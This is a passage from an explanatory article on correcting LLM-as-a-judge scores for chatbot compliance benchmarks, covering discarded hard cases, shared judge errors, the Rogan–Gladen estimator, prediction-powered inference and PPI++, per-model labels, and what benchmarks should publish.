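The final labels matched human verdicts in 85.0% of the 160 checks, with a kappa of 0.70. If the easy labels were 96.6% accurate and the hard ones 85.4%, about 92% of all labels should have been right. Based on the checks, the true figure is between roughly 79% and 90%, so the procedure seems to have worked less well on the real data than in the trial. One possible reason is that half of the 506 trial items were deliberately edited responses, which are often easier to judge than natural mistakes.

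### What disappears with the discarded items

Discarding unresolved items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it can remove hard cases. Losing them matters more when the purpose is to score a chatbot. Suppose the shop's judges correctly settle 900 of 1,000 replies and pass 828 of them, and half of the 100 unresolved replies also comply. The score on the settled replies is 92.0%, but the true compliance rate across all 1,000 is 87.8%. A model whose violations are subtle would benefit most, because more of its violations would be among the discarded replies.

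Sending disputed replies to people solves this problem, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the judges share. Suppose four judges each misjudge 10% of replies. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on about 1 reply in 10,000. But if they all interpret the topic rule as allowing advice about tea, and half of each judge's errors come from that, they will all be wrong on about 500 replies in 10,000, and nobody will check those replies because the judges agree. Adding a fifth judge with the same interpretation won't catch these errors.

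*RUBRICEVAL* can't show how common such errors are, because any item on which all four judges made the same mistake was either removed from the benchmark in the first round or given the wrong label in the second.

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes asking a person to review a case when a panel of judges disagrees. The proposal is part of a system for checking whether chatbots comply with regulations, and Dussert leaves testing it to future work. Dussert did test four small models as judges on 49 labelled cases, and they agreed with the labels only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 points. With judges this weak, a disagreement may be due more to the judges than to the reply, and people would have to review a large share of the cases.

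The shop should therefore also have people label a random sample of all replies, including those on which the judges agree. This is the only way to find errors the judges share, and the shop can use the same labels to correct its score. Labels from disputed replies alone would make the judges look far less accurate than they are.

### Correcting the judge's score

As before, let $s$ be the true pass rate, $m$ the measured one, and $g$ and $h$ the chances that the judge passes a compliant reply and a violation. Since $m = sg + (1-s)h$, the shop can estimate the true rate with

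$$\hat{s} = \frac{m-h}{g-h}.$$

Since 1978, epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for failure rates and states its main condition, that the judge does better than random guessing.

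Suppose the shop's judge grades 2,000 replies for the topic rule and passes 84%. People label another 200 random replies and find that 160 comply and 40 don't. The judge passes 152 of the 160 ($g = 0.95$) and 16 of the 40 ($h = 0.40$). The corrected score is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{0.84-0.40}{0.95-0.40} = 0.80.$$

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because $g$ and $h$ are themselves estimates. Here $h$ depends on only 40 replies. If the judge had passed 20 of them instead of 16, the corrected score would have been about 76%. Dividing by $g-h$, which is Youden's J, then magnifies every error. With $n$ judged replies, $n_1$ replies labeled compliant and $n_0$ labeled as violations, the variance is approximately

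$$\frac{1}{(g-h)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+\frac{s^2g(1-g)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-s)^2h(1-h)}{n_0}\right].$$

For the shop, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% plus or minus 7.9 points. The uncorrected score appears much more precise, at 84% plus or minus 1.6 points, but its interval doesn't contain the true value.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels when they calculate the interval. Otherwise, a judge that caught all 20 violations in a small sample would count as perfect.

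The 200 human labels alone would estimate the pass rate at 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, which is more precise than the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that if a judge is right about 90% of compliant replies and 90% of violations, their correction beats the same number of human labels only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judged replies. Strong models often score above that range. If the judge is right less than about 85% of the time on both kinds of reply, the correction never beats the human labels alone.

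In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of seven LLM judges was good enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. It doesn't estimate $g$ and $h$ separately. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the human pass rate on the labeled replies, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the rest:

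$$\hat{s}_{\text{PPI}} = m-(m_L-s_L).$$

Here $m_L$ and $s_L$ are the judge's and the human pass rates on the labeled replies. In the shop's sample, the judge passed 168 of 200 (84%) and people passed 160 (80%), so the judge's rate was four points too high. Subtracting four points from 84% gives 80% again.

The interval is narrower if the judge usually agrees with people, because the difference between their verdicts then varies less from reply to reply than the human verdicts do. But as *PPI++* (2023) explains, a poor judge can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* therefore adds a weight, $\lambda$:

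$$\hat{s}_{\text{PPI++}} = s_L+\lambda(m-m_L).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. *PPI++* sets $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, which gives a weight of about 0.6 for the shop. The next table compares the methods on the shop's data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 84% | ±1.6 points |
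| 200 human labels alone | 80% | ±5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 80% | ±7.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | 80% | ±4.5 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no method can be more precise than *PPI++* with the best weight without making further assumptions.

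The gain over using human labels alone is still modest. Adding 2,000 replies graded by the LLM judge narrowed the shop's interval from 5.5 points to 4.5, about as much as another 100 human labels would have. A better judge would narrow it more.

Prediction-powered inference also needs labeled replies that represent the ones being scored. Suppose the shop had collected extra violations to test its judge, so that its 200 labels covered 100 compliant replies and 100 violations. The judge would pass 135 of them (67.5%), while people would pass 100 (50%). Subtracting the 17.5-point difference from the judge's 84% pass rate would give 66.5%, which is much too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 80%, because it calculates the judge's error rate separately for compliant replies and violations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. *PPI++* is the better choice when the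 labeled sample is random. If the sample is enriched with violations, the shop can use Rogan–Gladen or weight the labels to match real traffic.

### Why each model needs its own labels

Reusing one set of human labels for every model saves money, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates on each model's responses. In the earlier example, the judge passed more of model B's violations than model A's. B therefore scored 86.6% and A 84.0%, although their true rates were 76% and 80%. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 84.7% for B and 80.0% for A, which widens B's false lead from 2.6 points to 4.7. Correcting B's score with its own error rates gives its true rate of 76%.

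Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology and math exam questions. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the last two methods.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | PPI++, labels for each model |
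|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead, but both judges put it well behind. The shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Because the judges come from different companies, a team might have taken their agreement as confirmation and been confident in the wrong ranking. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers, with a Youden's J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

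Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty. However, with judges this poor, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful, and *PPI++* identified the right winner but overestimated its lead.

Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and a confidence interval for the difference in J between models. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing labels, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. In math, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen even though the two models were practically tied.

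These were questions with known answers, and judges may be better or worse at grading obedience to a system prompt.

### What a benchmark should publish

A pass rate and a single figure for agreement with humans don't let anyone else apply these corrections. The most useful thing to publish is the material behind the score:

| Published material | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every conversation and response, with each grader's verdict on each constraint | Regrade the responses with another judge and read the disputed ones |
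| The checking code, judge model and version, judge prompts and scoring formula | Repeat the grading and find faulty checks |
| Each human rater's labels from before any discussion, and the way the team chose the sample | Measure how often people agree and decide which correction is valid |
| For each model, how many compliant replies and violations people labeled, and how many of each the judge passed | Calculate the judge's error rates and correct the score |
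| The number of empty, unreadable, unresolved and discarded items | Work out how much the missing verdicts could change the score |

McCauley and colleagues plan to release much of this for *IH-Benchmark* after peer review, including the judge prompts, the conversations and the verdict from each part of every check. Anyone could then replace the judge and recalculate the scores without running the models again.

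Fiedler adds that researchers should report whether their scores are corrected and by what method, whether models shared labels, and what the confidence intervals cover. The shop's plus or minus 1.6 points covers only the random variation in which replies the judge graded. When comparing two models on the same test cases, researchers should also keep both models' results for each case together when resampling, because the same cases may be hard for both.

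If J is low or differs a lot between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result. For the biology answers, that would have meant reporting that these judges couldn't reliably tell which model was better.
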